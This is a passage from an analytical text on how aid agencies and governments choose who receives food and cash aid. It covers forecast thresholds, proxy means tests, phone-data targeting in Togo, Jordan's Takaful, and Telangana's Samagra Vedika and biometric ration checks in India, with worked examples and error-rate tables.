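In this example, there are 100 districts. Ten have an 80% chance of crisis, twenty have a 30% chance and seventy have a 10% chance, so on average 21 will have a crisis. For simplicity, we assume that early aid always prevents one. The last three columns show the total harm, measured in false alarms, when a missed crisis counts as 1, 4 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

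| Act above | Alarms | False alarms | Missed crises | Cost if *M* = *F* | Cost if *M* = 4*F* | Cost if *M* = 19*F* |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 13 | 15 | 54 | 249 |
| 20% | 30 | 16 | 7 | 23 | 44 | 149 |
| 5% | 100 | 79 | 0 | 79 | 79 | 79 |

Using a threshold of 50%, a common default in classification software, means counting a missed famine as no worse than an unnecessary shipment. Few people would openly defend that. A threshold of 5% means counting a missed famine as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary shipment, which may be closer to what most people believe, but it would send aid to every district in the example.

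When money is short, the budget may set the threshold. An office that can afford ten responses will choose the ten districts with an 80% chance of crisis, whatever its managers think a life is worth. False alarms can also make donors less willing to believe the next warning, and successful early aid can look just like a false alarm because it prevents the predicted crisis.

### Paying before the crisis

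The main argument for sending aid on the basis of a forecast, known as *anticipatory action*, is that help is cheaper and does more good before people run out of food. An agency can move supplies while the roads are open, and a family that gets help early may not have to sell the animals it lives on. In a joint warning carried by allAfrica, WFP and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization argued that famine is "almost always predictable and preventable". They also named conflict as the main driver of hunger in 14 of 16 hotspots, and sending food early can't do much for people under siege.

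WFP says every dollar it invests in anticipatory action saves at least seven. If each dollar saved seven when a predicted crisis was real and nothing otherwise, early aid would pay for itself whenever the chance of a crisis was above one in seven, or about 14%. But in its release, WFP doesn't cite a study or trial for the figure or explain whether the calculation includes false alarms.

A randomised trial could test the claim by drawing lots among districts with similar forecasts to decide which gets aid first. In a country where WFP can reach only one person in ten, the draw needn't reduce the number of people WFP helps.

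Even if the seven-to-one figure is right, money spent on a forecast can't feed someone who is hungry today, and the people who go without now may not be the ones who benefit later. Donors have mostly waited so far, and anticipatory action frameworks received only 1% of international humanitarian assistance in 2025, according to Machefer and colleagues.

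## Scoring households by predicted poverty

A forecast can identify a hungry district, but an office with food for only a third of its families still has to choose among them. If the office has survey data, it can estimate each family's poverty with a proxy means test. Governments in at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests for social programmes, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Most of the detailed evidence comes from programmes that give cash rather than food.

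### Building a proxy means test

The first step is to measure how much a sample of households consumes. In 2018 and 2019, Togo's statistics institute interviewed 6,171 households for about three hours each, covering more than 200 food and non-food items. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) used the results to build a test in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*.

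Few poor countries could afford such interviews for everyone, so the next step is to find short questions whose answers predict consumption. *Household poverty classification in data-scarce environments* (2017) gives two examples: what material a family's roof is, and whether every child aged 6 to 12 attends school. In Togo, a program picked the 12 traits that together best predicted consumption per person. A regression then gives each trait a weight, choosing weights that bring the estimates close to the consumption measured in the sample:

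log *ĉ* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₁₂*x*₁₂

Here *ĉ* is estimated consumption per person, the *x*'s are the household's answers and the *b*'s are the weights. Interviewers then ask everyone the short questions, software calculates the scores and an official sets the cut-off, which can be a fixed poverty line or depend on how many households the budget can cover.

Because the formula uses logarithms, each trait multiplies the estimate of a household's consumption. Suppose a formula starts at $1.60 a day, subtracts 7% for each household member after the first and adds 25% for a metal roof. A family of six with a thatched roof is estimated to consume $1.11. A second family of six has a metal roof, so its estimate is $1.39. With a cut-off of $1.17, only the first family receives aid. If the second family's only earner dies, the household shrinks to five and its estimated consumption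 rises to $1.50.

Real tests use more traits but still leave much of the variation in consumption unexplained. The Togo test explained 48% of it, which is about normal for a national test, and a version for rural areas explained only 17%. A weak fit also pulls estimates towards the average. At 48%, a household that consumes half the typical amount will get an estimate of roughly 72% of the typical amount (0.5 to the power 0.48). At 17%, the estimate is 89%.

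Many poor households therefore score above the cut-off when the poverty line is fixed. Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle found this pattern in nine African countries in *A Poor Means Test?* (2018). Standard tests filtered out many people who weren't poor, but also many who were. Fitting the formula to the poorer end of the population usually worked better.

An office can avoid part of the problem by ranking households and serving those with the lowest scores first until the money runs out. This works because pulling every estimate towards the average doesn't change the order. But the ranking still contains errors. When Aiken and colleagues simulated a national programme for the poorest 29%, the test missed 37% of them. This figure is optimistic because they built and checked the formula with the same survey, and tests in actual use become less accurate over time.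 *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) reports exclusion and inclusion errors both above 25% in Latin America and other regions.

*Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) notes that machine learning often improves targeting only modestly, and examines how an agency should use imperfect estimates of household income. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the prediction errors and the range of incomes, another rule never does worse on average than the obvious one of treating each estimate as the household's true income, and sometimes does better. Its measure of success gives larger poverty gaps more weight and penalises payments that lift people above the poverty line. An agency could therefore improve its choices without collecting more data.

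### Phone records instead of interviews

Togo's government launched Novissi in April 2020, when lockdowns had stopped many people from working and food insecurity was widespread. The programme provided cash rather than food, paying about $20 a month to men and $22.50 to women. It first served informal workers around the capital, whom officials identified from a voter register. Later the government wanted to reach the rural poor, with help from the charity GiveDirectly. But the government had no register of household poverty, and the last census, from 2011, contained no information on wealth.

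Aiken and colleagues replaced the household interview with satellite images and phone records. Existing models had estimated the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo from satellite images. The researchers averaged these estimates to rank the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, and the government chose the poorest 100. The researchers then surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers by phone and matched their answers to records of calls, texts, data use and mobile payments. They used gradient boosting, the method behind HungerMap, to find which patterns went with poverty and to score the other subscribers. There was enough money for 29% of the people who registered.

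Much of the phone model's accuracy came from location. In the rural survey, predictions based only on where people made calls had a correlation of 0.35 with measured poverty, compared with 0.41 for the full model, which also used hundreds of other details.

The table below shows the exclusion error for the poorest 29% under each method. The rural column covers the 100 cantons, and the national column comes from a simulation using 4,171 households with active phones.

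| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Choosing at random | 70% | 71% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty score | not measured | 40% |
| Proxy means test | not measured | 37% |

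The paper's main finding is that the phone method reduced exclusion errors by 4–21%, in relative terms, compared with the geographic options. The largest reduction was from 67% to 53% in the rural programme, and the smallest was from 52% to 50% in the national simulation. The phone method's errors were 9–35% higher than those of methods that need a full household register, which Togo didn't have.

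Of every 100 of the poorest people, the phone method would select 47, the better geographic method 39 and a lottery about 30. The phone method was a real improvement for a government that had to act within months, but the alternatives were weak, and it would still miss more than half of the people it was supposed to find.

The rural result is also weak because the phone survey didn't measure consumption. Aiken and colleagues instead judged who was poor by their 12-trait proxy means test. The 53% therefore measures disagreement with another estimate, and the number of poor people the programme missed could be quite different. The national simulation is a better check because it used measured consumption.

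The model also needed recent data. When the researchers used a model and phone records from about 18 months earlier, the share of payments that went to the right people fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, nearly as much as the phone method had gained over targeting by geography.

### Who couldn't get the money

Novissi could not pay anyone without access to a phone. In rural Togo, 71% of men owned one in 2018–2019 but only 33% of women did. These figures somewhat overstate how many people were excluded, because people could register their own SIM card on a borrowed phone. But the households Novissi could reach tended to be a little better off. Those that gave the national survey a phone number consumed $2.56 per person per day, while those that didn't consumed $1.75.

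Aiken and colleagues checked the model for bias and found no systematic tendency to wrongly exclude women more often than men. However, they ran this check on households with active phones and recorded the sex of the household head, so the data didn't include the women most likely to miss out on Novissi.

Registration excluded even more people. In the eligible areas, between 35% and 40% of voters tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after an average of four attempts. The model selected 61% of the poorest people who registered. Multiplying these figures suggests that the programme reached only 15 to 18% of the poorest voters. This rough estimate combines several data sources and doesn't count people whose phones had no recent activity to score.

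Even a perfect model, with money for everyone it selected, would have reached only 25 to 29%. If I had run Novissi, I would have wanted more radio advertisements and help with registration before another improvement to the algorithm.

### The poorest or those who gain most

Every method described so far predicts how poor a household is. A model could instead predict how much a household would benefit from aid, which corresponds to the "largest gain" principle that Das took from Elster. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) tested whether the two approaches select the same households.

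Researchers used a trial in rural Kenya in which GiveDirectly gave $1,000, about 75% of a household's average annual spending, to households with thatched roofs in randomly chosen villages. They surveyed families between 9 and 31 months after payments were scheduled to start and analysed 4,749 households. A machine-learning model used 16 traits of the kind found in proxy means tests to predict how much each household would consume per person without the money and how much the money would raise its total consumption. The researchers then compared the half predicted to be poorest without the money with the half predicted to gain most from it.

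Only 26% of the half of households that would gain most from cash were also in the poorest half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The poorest half consumed 45% less per person than the half that would gain most, but the second group gained 64% more from the cash. Whether the uncertainty range for that difference in gains includes zero depends on how it is calculated. The differences for assets and income were smaller and could easily be due to chance.

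Which half a planner should choose depends on how much more an extra dollar counts when it goes to a poorer person. If every dollar counts the same, the planner should choose those who gain most. When Haushofer and colleagues tried formulas that give poorer people more weight, they found that a planner would switch to the poorest half only if the planner disliked inequality as much as someone who would take $36 for certain over a coin toss for $100 or nothing. The published version, *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025, *American Economic Review*), concludes that targeting only the poorest makes sense only under "extremely redistributive" preferences.

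A rough check using the group averages makes the choice look closer. One half gained 1.64 times as much as the poorest half, so the poorest half should come first if a dollar counts more than 1.64 times as much there. With α = 1 in the fairness formula from the warehouse example, a dollar's value is inversely proportional to consumption, so it counts about 1.8 times as much in the poorest half, just enough to put that half first. Aiken and colleagues used the equivalent of α = 3 for Togo, which raises the weight to almost 6. Haushofer and colleagues worked household by household and report similar results with this family of formulas, so the averages may hide something important. Still, I wouldn't remove the poorest families from a food list based on this trial.

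The results for food are another reason for caution. On an index of problems such as skipped meals, the poorest half improved as much as the half that the model expected to gain most, but total food consumption rose about twice as much in the second group. These results are compatible because every household got the same sum, whatever its size. Household size was the best predictor of both poverty and gain, and larger households were better off per person and responded more to the cash. Food rations usually increase with household size, so larger households would probably lose some of this advantage in a food programme.

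Gains from aid are also harder to predict than poverty, because nobody can observe the same household both with and without it. When the researchers used ordinary regression to choose recipients, it predicted an average gain more than twice the actual one. An agency relying on that prediction would have overstated the gains to its donors.

Selecting households by expected gain also raises a moral problem, because it would pass over many widows' households and households with few working-age adults, which tended to gain less from the cash. These households might need longer support instead of a single payment. Haushofer and colleagues do, however, cite a cash programme in Niger where researchers found no evidence of a trade-off between selecting by poverty and selecting by gain.

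### Recovering the weights behind Progresa

If some people gain more from a programme than others, the list of recipients alone isn't enough to tell whom the programme values most. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) develops a method for separating how much people gain from how much the programme values them. It applies the method to Progresa, the Mexican cash programme whose founding law contains the squared-gap formula.

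The method starts with a randomised trial, from which a machine-learning model estimates how much each type of household gains in consumption, child health and schooling. It then takes the programme's actual ranking of households and searches for the welfare weights that best reproduce it. In simplified form, the value of helping household *i* is

value = *μ*ᵢ × (gain in consumption + *λ*₁ × gain in health + *λ*₂ × gain in schooling + *C*)

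where *μ*ᵢ is the weight on the household, the *λ*'s show how much health and schooling count relative to consumption, and *C* is any value in providing the programme regardless of its effects. If the programme ranks one household above another, the first should have the higher value, apart from random error.

Suppose aid raises consumption by 150 in one group and by 100 in another, and nothing else matters. A programme that gives both groups the same priority implicitly values each unit of gain in the first group two-thirds as much as in the second.

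Something similar happened in Progresa, where Indigenous households were more likely to qualify but benefited so much more than other households that the ranking implied a weight 11.7% lower for them. The implied weight fell by 0.14% for each 1% increase in income and rose by 5.7% for each additional household member. It was 32.8% lower if the household head had a high school education. When Björkegren and colleagues surveyed Mexican residents in 2021, they stated similar preferences.

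Officials ranked households by poverty and probably didn't know how much each group would gain, so this result doesn't mean that they cared less about indigenous people. But it shows that a formula can favour a group in its rankings and still give it less priority than equal weights would require. A legislator wouldn't have discovered this by reading the formula in the law, which describes the size of a household's poverty gap but not what the money would do for the household.

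The recovered weights depend on what an analyst includes. If nutrition matters to officials but isn't among the measured outcomes, the method gives it no weight, and their concern for it may show up as a preference for some type of household. The method also needs a trial that includes people above and below the cut-off. Few emergency food programmes have one, so auditors would struggle to use the method where rations are shortest.

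Björkegren and colleagues also used the estimated effects to simulate who should receive the same anti-poverty programme under other priorities. A planner who cared only about schooling should have favoured richer households, while one who cared only about health should have favoured indigenous ones.

### Jordan's 57 indicators

Jordan uses a scoring formula in Takaful, a cash programme that began in 2019 with World Bank support and pays families roughly $56 to $192 a month, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice. The software first removes families that fail basic eligibility rules, then ranks the rest by estimated economic vulnerability. It uses 57 indicators, including household size and ownership of cars, livestock or businesses (Toh and Braunschweiger, 2023, *Jordan*). Water consumption and the age of the family car also count, according to Middle East Eye's *Jordan*.

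Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) criticises the programme for errors, discriminatory criteria and stereotypes about poverty. Owners of modest businesses, for instance, can miss out on support even when their families are going hungry. Amos Toh, a researcher at the organisation, told the Associated Press (2023) that people's hardships didn't fit "an algorithm's rigid model of what poverty should look like".

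Any proxy means test will produce cases like these. Car owners may be richer on average, but a particular family may keep an old car because it lives far from work. A large family can use more water than a small one without having more money. Families like these can't easily contest a score based on averages. Adding indicators helps only if they capture such differences, and even 57 can't describe every way of being poor.

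Human Rights Watch writes that the World Bank has acknowledged error, mismanagement and corruption in targeted programmes, but is funding technology that it claims will make them more accurate, reliable and efficient. The Bank's claim could be true of Takaful even if every story in the Human Rights Watch report is accurate. The report relies on interviews and the Bank's own documents, which can show how poor families are wrongly excluded but not what share of them are.

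Judging the defence would require comparing Takaful's error rate with that of a realistic alternative. WFP's separate refugee programme in Jordan offers some support for scoring, because careful selection there did less harm than cutting everyone's aid. But that comparison applies when money has already run short, and Human Rights Watch (2023) wants to change that starting point by having the Bank and the government move towards universal social protection.

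### Neighbours, formulas or everyone

Villagers can choose recipients without a formula. In *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Vivi Alatas, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues compared the two approaches in 640 Indonesian villages. They randomly assigned each village to a proxy means test, a community meeting that ranked households from richest to poorest, or a combination of the two. Measured against a consumption line of $2 a day, the test misclassified about 30% of households and the meetings about 33%. That difference would have little effect on how much a typical programme reduced poverty.

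Local elites didn't seem to cause the additional errors. Villagers appeared to have a different idea of poverty from the economists, and they were more satisfied with the meetings' lists. If their idea was better, some of the meetings' "errors" weren't errors. In a study that Haushofer and colleagues cite, chiefs in Malawi directed farm supplies to families who could get more out of them than the families a strict formula would have chosen.

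Unlike the Indonesian comparison, *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) treats the households that communities selected as the truly poor ones. It tests how well different models find those households in Burkina Faso and Indonesia. A model trained on some communities' rankings made fewer errors on average than a proxy means test. The proxy means test looks better when consumption data define who is poor, so an agency has to decide whose definition of poverty it accepts before comparing error rates.

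Universal provision avoids selection errors by giving something to everyone, but on a fixed budget it gives each person less. Using data from Indonesia and Peru, Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken concluded in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (2018) that targeting could do considerably more good despite its mistakes. With the rural Novissi budget of about $4 million, for example, universal provision would pay all 154,238 registrants $26 each, while targeting could pay 29% of them $89 each.

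| Who gets paid | Share of the poorest 29% who receive money | Payment | Average across the poorest 29% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 100% | $26 | $26 |
| People in the poorest prefectures | 39% | $89 | $35 |
| People with the lowest phone scores | 47% | $89 | $42 |
| Exactly the right people | 100% | $89 | $89 |

These figures apply the survey's error rates to registrants, so they are approximate. Phone scoring would send the poorest group 62% more money than equal payments, but 53% of that group would get nothing. A supporter of universal provision can reasonably object that a higher average doesn't help the people who get nothing. In Aiken and colleagues' welfare calculations, every targeting method beat equal payments if planners set the number of recipients well, even with the heavy weight on the poorest.

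Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle reached a less favourable conclusion about proxy means tests. In their nine African countries, equal payments, or payments based on a simple scorecard of household members, reduced poverty as much or nearly as much. One likely reason for the difference is the share of people who are poor. If 29% of people are poor, a perfect list can give each of them 3.4 times as much as equal shares would. In Togo's rural phone survey, 76% were below $1.90 a day, so a perfect list could give each poor person only 1.3 times as much. Errors and the cost of the survey can cancel out such a small advantage.

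This fits WFP's advice to give everyone smaller rations only where households are about equally short of food. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* observes that little earlier research had compared the benefit of a more accurate test with that of spending the same money on the programme itself. The paper extends a framework that Aiken and colleagues tested on cash transfers in Bangladesh in 2025.

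### Households that change their answers

A scoring formula gives people a reason to look poorer. In the invented example, the family with the metal roof would qualify if it told the interviewer the roof was thatch. A family might also keep a leaking thatched roof for another year in the hope of a payment. That would be worse, because the programme would be causing some of the poverty it measured.

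Banerjee, Hanna, Olken and Sudarno Sumarto looked for both reactions in an experiment across Indonesia, published in 2020. In randomly selected provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards to a census that it used to choose aid recipients. Six months later, households in those provinces reported owning fewer televisions, though the effect later faded. Television sales didn't change, so people seem to have hidden some televisions from interviewers but kept buying them.

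Officials can manipulate scores too. In Colombia, Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that household scores began to bunch just on the eligible side of the cut-off after local officials received the formula. The bunching was greater where mayoral elections were more competitive. Stricter checks on families' answers wouldn't have solved this, because some of the people responsible for the interviews had an interest in the result.

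Keeping the formula secret makes cheating harder, but it also prevents an honest family from spotting a mistake. Phone-based scoring is somewhat secret by nature, since few people could work out which of several hundred details would lower their score. Aiken and colleagues warn that people might game a simpler rule, such as paying those who spend least on calls, if a government used it repeatedly. Even with the complicated model, people could lose out by accident. About 27% of Novissi registrations in late 2020 had no matching phone history, probably because many people had bought a new SIM card or registered with one they rarely used.

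## Automated cancellation and biometric checks in India's ration system

India's ration system relies more on disqualifying families than on estimating how poor they are with proxy means tests. Each state lists things that a cardholder may not have, such as a car or a government job, and officials now use software for much of the search for families that have them.

Under the National Food Security Act of 2013, most recipients are legally entitled to 5 kg of grain per person per month, which has been free since 2023. They collect it from a licensed shop using a ration card that names the members of their household. The central government supplies grain for up to 75% of the rural population and 50% of the urban population, and the states choose the households, according to Hindustan Times' *PDS checks*. These limits allow for about 813.5 million people, and 786.3 million were on the lists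 in October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Cars, ACs, Govt Jobs, Yet Getting Free Ration*.

The government's best argument for removing people comes from this ceiling. Once a state has filled all its places, a prosperous shop owner with a ration card keeps a poorer person from getting one.

### From thirty databases to one family

The best-documented checking system is Samagra Vedika, which the southern state of Telangana adopted to verify welfare claimants. It draws on up to 30 government databases. The company Posidex built it in 2016 for the police in Hyderabad, the state capital, to profile people of interest. Telangana tried it on food cards the same year and extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation by Indian journalists and Al Jazeera.

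These databases record names and addresses differently, so a simple search won't connect them. One may list N Radha Murali Krishna and another N Radha Muralee Krishna. Samagra Vedika therefore uses *entity resolution*, software that decides whether records in different databases belong to the same person. Amnesty International explained the technique in 2024, piecing together Telangana's version from public documents. Together with the journalists' findings, its account gives this sequence:

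1. The software cleans the records and groups those that might match, so that it doesn't have to compare every record with every other.
2. It compares pairs of records, apparently by name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name, and scores how likely each pair is to describe one person.
3. It treats pairs that pass a threshold as matches and gathers each person's records into a single profile.
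4. It checks the profile against the eligibility rules. One match that breaks any rule, such as a car registration, is enough to mark a family ineligible.
5. An official decides. Officials must consult the system first, and they can overrule it only by giving reasons and evidence. Agreeing with it takes neither.

The threshold in the third step determines which mistakes are more common. Suppose two records of the same man, one with a misspelled name and an old address, score 80 out of 100, while the records of two strangers with similar names in the same city score 85. Any threshold low enough to link the first pair also links the second. A threshold above 85 avoids linking the strangers, but it also misses a car owner whose name is misspelled.

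Larger registers make false matches more likely. If a stranger's record has a one-in-ten-million chance of being mistaken for the applicant's, comparing the applicant with a million vehicle owners still gives an almost 10% chance of at least one false match. Accurate birth dates and addresses lower the risk, while a common name raises it, so these errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across the population.

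### Syed Ali and Syed Hyder Ali

When the investigation came out, Bismillah Bee was a 67-year-old widow who lived with 12 relatives in three rooms in a Hyderabad slum and peeled garlic for a living. Her old ration card had let her and her husband, a rickshaw puller, buy up to 12 kg of rice at 1 rupee a kilogram, compared with a market price of about 40 rupees.

The state cancelled the card in 2016. Bee applied for a new one, and in 2021 officials refused it because Samagra Vedika had wrongly listed her husband, Syed Ali, as a car owner. The system had matched him with a man called Syed Hyder Ali. Her husband was dying of mouth cancer at the time, and nobody visited the house to check for a car.

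ASEEM, a local charity, helped Bee trace the vehicle to its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong and then turned her down again, saying that the family earned too much, which according to the investigation was also untrue. In January 2024 she was still waiting. (The false match explains the refusal in 2021. Why the state had cancelled her card five years earlier is less clear.)

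Maher Bee, another Hyderabad resident, was also excluded because of a car her family didn't own. Her husband has a paralysed leg and can't drive. In November 2023 the state's High Court found her eligible, but she had to wait until the government next issued cards. In the meantime she was buying the scheme's rice from dealers who had diverted it, at 10 rupees a kilogram instead of three. The check was meant to stop this kind of diversion, but excluding her added to the demand for diverted rice.

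Jayesh Ranjan, the head of Telangana's IT department, defended the system to the journalists by saying that earlier in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion, which was opaque and led to corruption. That is a serious argument, and anyone who has had to bribe a clerk for a ration card will probably agree. But discretion also lets an official look around a three-room house and conclude that nobody in it owns a car. Officials in several states told The Reporters' Collective, the group behind the investigation, that they simply reject anyone the algorithm labels rich, because people "lie and hide their wealth".

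### How many cancellations were wrong?

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. Samagra Vedika didn't exist until 2016, so it can't have caused all of these. The government at first claimed that all the families were fraudulent and that removing them had saved large sums.

SQ Masood, an activist who works with ASEEM, challenged the cancellations in court. The state's High Court dismissed his petition, and he appealed to the Supreme Court. At the hearing, the judges said the state could not cancel cards before verifying them, as *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports. In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (Supreme Court of India, 2022), the two judges ordered the state to verify in the field all of the roughly 1.9 million cards it had cancelled under a 2016 central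 directive. They also ordered its most senior civil servant to say under oath what checks, if any, the state had made before cancelling them.

The order led to the only large count of mistakes, but the latest public figures end in July 2022. People often quote these numbers as if they measured the same thing.

| Figure | Number | What it counts |
|---|---:|---|
| Cards cancelled, 2014–2019 | over 1,860,000 | All cancellations, right or wrong |
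| Requests for a new check | 491,899 | Families who came forward after the order |
| Requests decided | 205,734 | Cases finished by July 2022 |
| Cards approved | 15,471 | The nearest thing to proven mistakes |
| Estimate for all who asked | about 37,000 | Assumes the remaining requests had the same approval rate |
| Estimate for all 1.9 million cards | about 143,000 | Assumes families who never asked were like those who did |

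The last two rows are simple projections from the 7.5% of decided requests that the state approved. The journalists treat 7.5% as a minimum rate of wrongful cancellation. The true rate may be higher, because officials were reviewing their own department's decisions, and Bee's experience shows that a family could disprove one reason for cancellation and then be given another. But some families may have become eligible only after losing their cards, and those with the strongest claims were more likely to make a request, so 143,000 could be far too high.

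The state had claimed that it linked a house or vehicle to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. The investigation presents 7.5% as a rebuttal, but the two percentages have different denominators. The state's figure covers one type of error across all cases, while the 7.5% figure covers reopened cancellations, whatever their cause.

Experience elsewhere suggests the share can be much higher. In the northern state of Haryana, which links welfare records through a family ID, the chief minister admitted that 44,050 of the 63,353 pensioners removed from the rolls (70%) were eligible. The programme pays pensions rather than grain, but its method is similar.

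Amnesty tried to measure the software's error rate directly. Telangana had refused to release the code, saying the company had rights over it, so the researchers planned to run invented records through EntityMatch, the commercial product on which Samagra Vedika is based. They spent a year designing and attempting the test but never completed it because access cost too much. Families who want to find out why the system lists them as car owners have far fewer resources than Amnesty.

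### A million families checked

Ranjan told South First (*Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, 2024) that the algorithm filtered spurious applications with up to 95% efficiency, an improvement on 84%. If he meant that it catches 95% of ineligible families, that would save public money, but the figure doesn't measure how many eligible families the algorithm wrongly flags.

That depends on the false-match rate and on how many families are eligible to begin with. If officials check *N* families, a share *q* of them is ineligible and the software wrongly disqualifies a share *f* of the rest, then

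eligible families who lose food = *N* × (1 − *q*) × *f*.

For *q*, we can use a study that the central government commissioned in 2025–26. It found that 13.2% of households receiving free grain nationally didn't meet their state's criteria, compared with only 1% in Haryana. In the table, we assume a million families, officials who follow every flag, and Ranjan's 95% for detection. We show results for the top of Telangana's claimed error range and for one-fifth of that rate.

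| Ineligible families | False-match rate | Eligible families cut off | Ineligible families removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 13.2% | 5% | 43,400 | 125,400 | 26% |
| 13.2% | 1% | 8,680 | 125,400 | 6% |
| 1% | 5% | 49,500 | 9,500 | 84% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,900 | 9,500 | 51% |

At a false-match rate of 5%, more than 43,000 eligible families lose food for every million families checked. The results get worse when a government repeats the checks, as the lower half of the table shows. Once it has removed most of the ineligible families, most of the families it disqualifies in the next round are entitled to their food. On a list like Haryana's, even software that is right about 99% of eligible families is wrong in half of its removals.

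Using more databases can also raise the rate at which honest families are mistaken for someone else, though officials may see each one as another way to catch fraud. If each of 30 databases has a 0.2% chance of producing a false match for a family, and the errors are independent, the family has a 5.8% chance of at least one false match.

### What Telangana does now

In January 2024 Telangana was still using Samagra Vedika to check applications for new cards. It has since added more human checks. In 2025 teams went door to door to look for vehicles and inspect applicants' electricity bills, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door*. Murthy (2025) reports in *Telangana* that the state had approved 369,095 new cards and rejected 16,391 applications by mid-July that year. It is unclear how much Samagra Vedika still contributes to these decisions.

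Telangana's ration cards covered 28.1 million people at the time of the door-to-door checks. By July 2026 they covered 34 million, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet*. Some of the added names may be duplicates or people who don't qualify, but adding almost six million people has probably helped wrongly excluded families more than the court-ordered review, which had restored 15,471 cards according to the latest public figures.

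The state is still looking for people to remove, but it now promises to investigate first. In January 2026 it sent the districts lists of suspected ineligible cardholders, and officials told ETV Bharat that nobody needed to worry merely because their name was on one (*రేషన్కార్డుదారులకు షాకింగ్ న్యూస్!*, 2026). Another field inquiry looked into people who hadn't collected food for six months and led to plans to delete 76,842 names (Hyderabad News Hunt, *76,842 ration cards to be cancelled after ground-level verification*).

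In May 2026 Telangana's chief minister ordered a single card for all welfare benefits, based on AI profiling and a drive to collect data on every citizen. The stated aims are to end duplicate benefits and reduce delays (*Telangana CM Orders Unified Card for All Welfare Benefits Tracking*, 2026). If the new system links records as Samagra Vedika does, one false match could affect a family's food, pension and housing at the same time.

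### Fingerprints at the shop

People on the list must still prove their identity when they collect their grain. At most shops, a cardholder puts a finger on a small machine, which sends the print to be compared with the one stored under their Aadhaar number, India's biometric identity number. Worn fingertips, a weak signal or a ration card not linked to an Aadhaar number can leave an eligible person without food.

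Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested this requirement in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, and published the results in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020). The experiment covered 132 sub-districts with about 15 million people. The researchers randomly chose 87 sub-districts where the government would introduce fingerprint checks first and 45 where it would wait. They compared the grain the government sent with what households said they received, and counted the difference as leakage.

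The fingerprint checks alone didn't reduce leakage, and they made the average household spend slightly more time and money collecting food. Households that hadn't already linked an Aadhaar number to their card, a little under a quarter of the total, received 10% less. Averaged over all households, the loss was only about 2%, so a government looking only at the average could easily miss it.

A likely reason for the disappointing result is that a fingerprint shows who came to the shop but not how much grain they took home. A dealer can scan a genuine customer's finger, record 20 kg, hand over 18 and sell the rest.

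In 2017 Jharkhand began to use the machines' records against the dealers as well. It calculated how much grain each dealer should have left and sent that much less the next time. Leakage fell sharply, but households also received less. Between a fifth and a third of the grain the government saved came out of their rations. Many dealers no longer had the leftover stock that the records showed, and they seem to have passed part of the shortage on to their customers. The state dropped the policy within months. This evidence is weaker than the trial because it compares the same places before and after the change, but the pattern is hard to explain by other causes.

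Biometric checks don't always have this effect. In an earlier experiment in Andhra Pradesh, the same three researchers found that biometric smartcards reduced leakage in a public jobs programme without reducing access. Officials continued to pay people who had no smartcard. This suggests that access depends less on the scanner's accuracy than on what happens when someone can't use it.

India's food ministry seems to accept in principle that no one should be denied grain because of a failed scan or a network fault. The central government has advised states of this, according to an official cited in Hindustan Times' *Haryana deletes 27 lakh ration cards in four years*. Shops can try another finger, an iris scan or a code sent by phone, and the machines can work offline. But customers depend on the dealer to offer these options, and can't insist on them if they don't know they exist.

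### Faces and grain machines

India's village childcare centres, called anganwadis, give take-home rations to pregnant women, new mothers and children aged six months to three years. Since July 2025, the women and child development ministry has required workers to verify recipients by face recognition, using its Poshan Tracker app. A worker first registers a woman's face against her Aadhaar record, then photographs her again when she collects food. For a child, the app checks the face of a parent or guardian.

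The ministry's reason for the check is that food should reach only the person registered for it. Workers have reported weak signals, old phones and faces that no longer match an Aadhaar photograph. Registration also requires a one-time code, which may go to the phone of a husband who works in another city. These reports show how the check fails but not how often. The possible savings are modest because the food is a supplement for groups who are easy to recognise in a village. A worker who sees a pregnant neighbour every week learns little about her identity from an app. A missed ration, however, can do lasting harm.

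Fingerprint checks can't stop a dealer from giving short weight. Annapurti, a "grain ATM" that WFP showed at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, can prevent this if it measures correctly, because it weighs out the ration itself after a biometric check. WFP's country head said that it is quick, accurate and dignified, and gives people access at any hour (Global Issues' *Grain ATMs and hunger maps*). Families need not lose a day's wages to queue.

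The article covers an exhibition and quotes only WFP and UN officials, so it does not test how well the machines perform. It mentions no failures and gives no rate of failed scans. WFP is already expanding the scheme in India and has taken it to Nepal. The machines could well be better than a dishonest shopkeeper, but round-the-clock access is of little use to someone whose fingerprint scan fails at midnight unless there is a person they can call.

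### What counts as a saving

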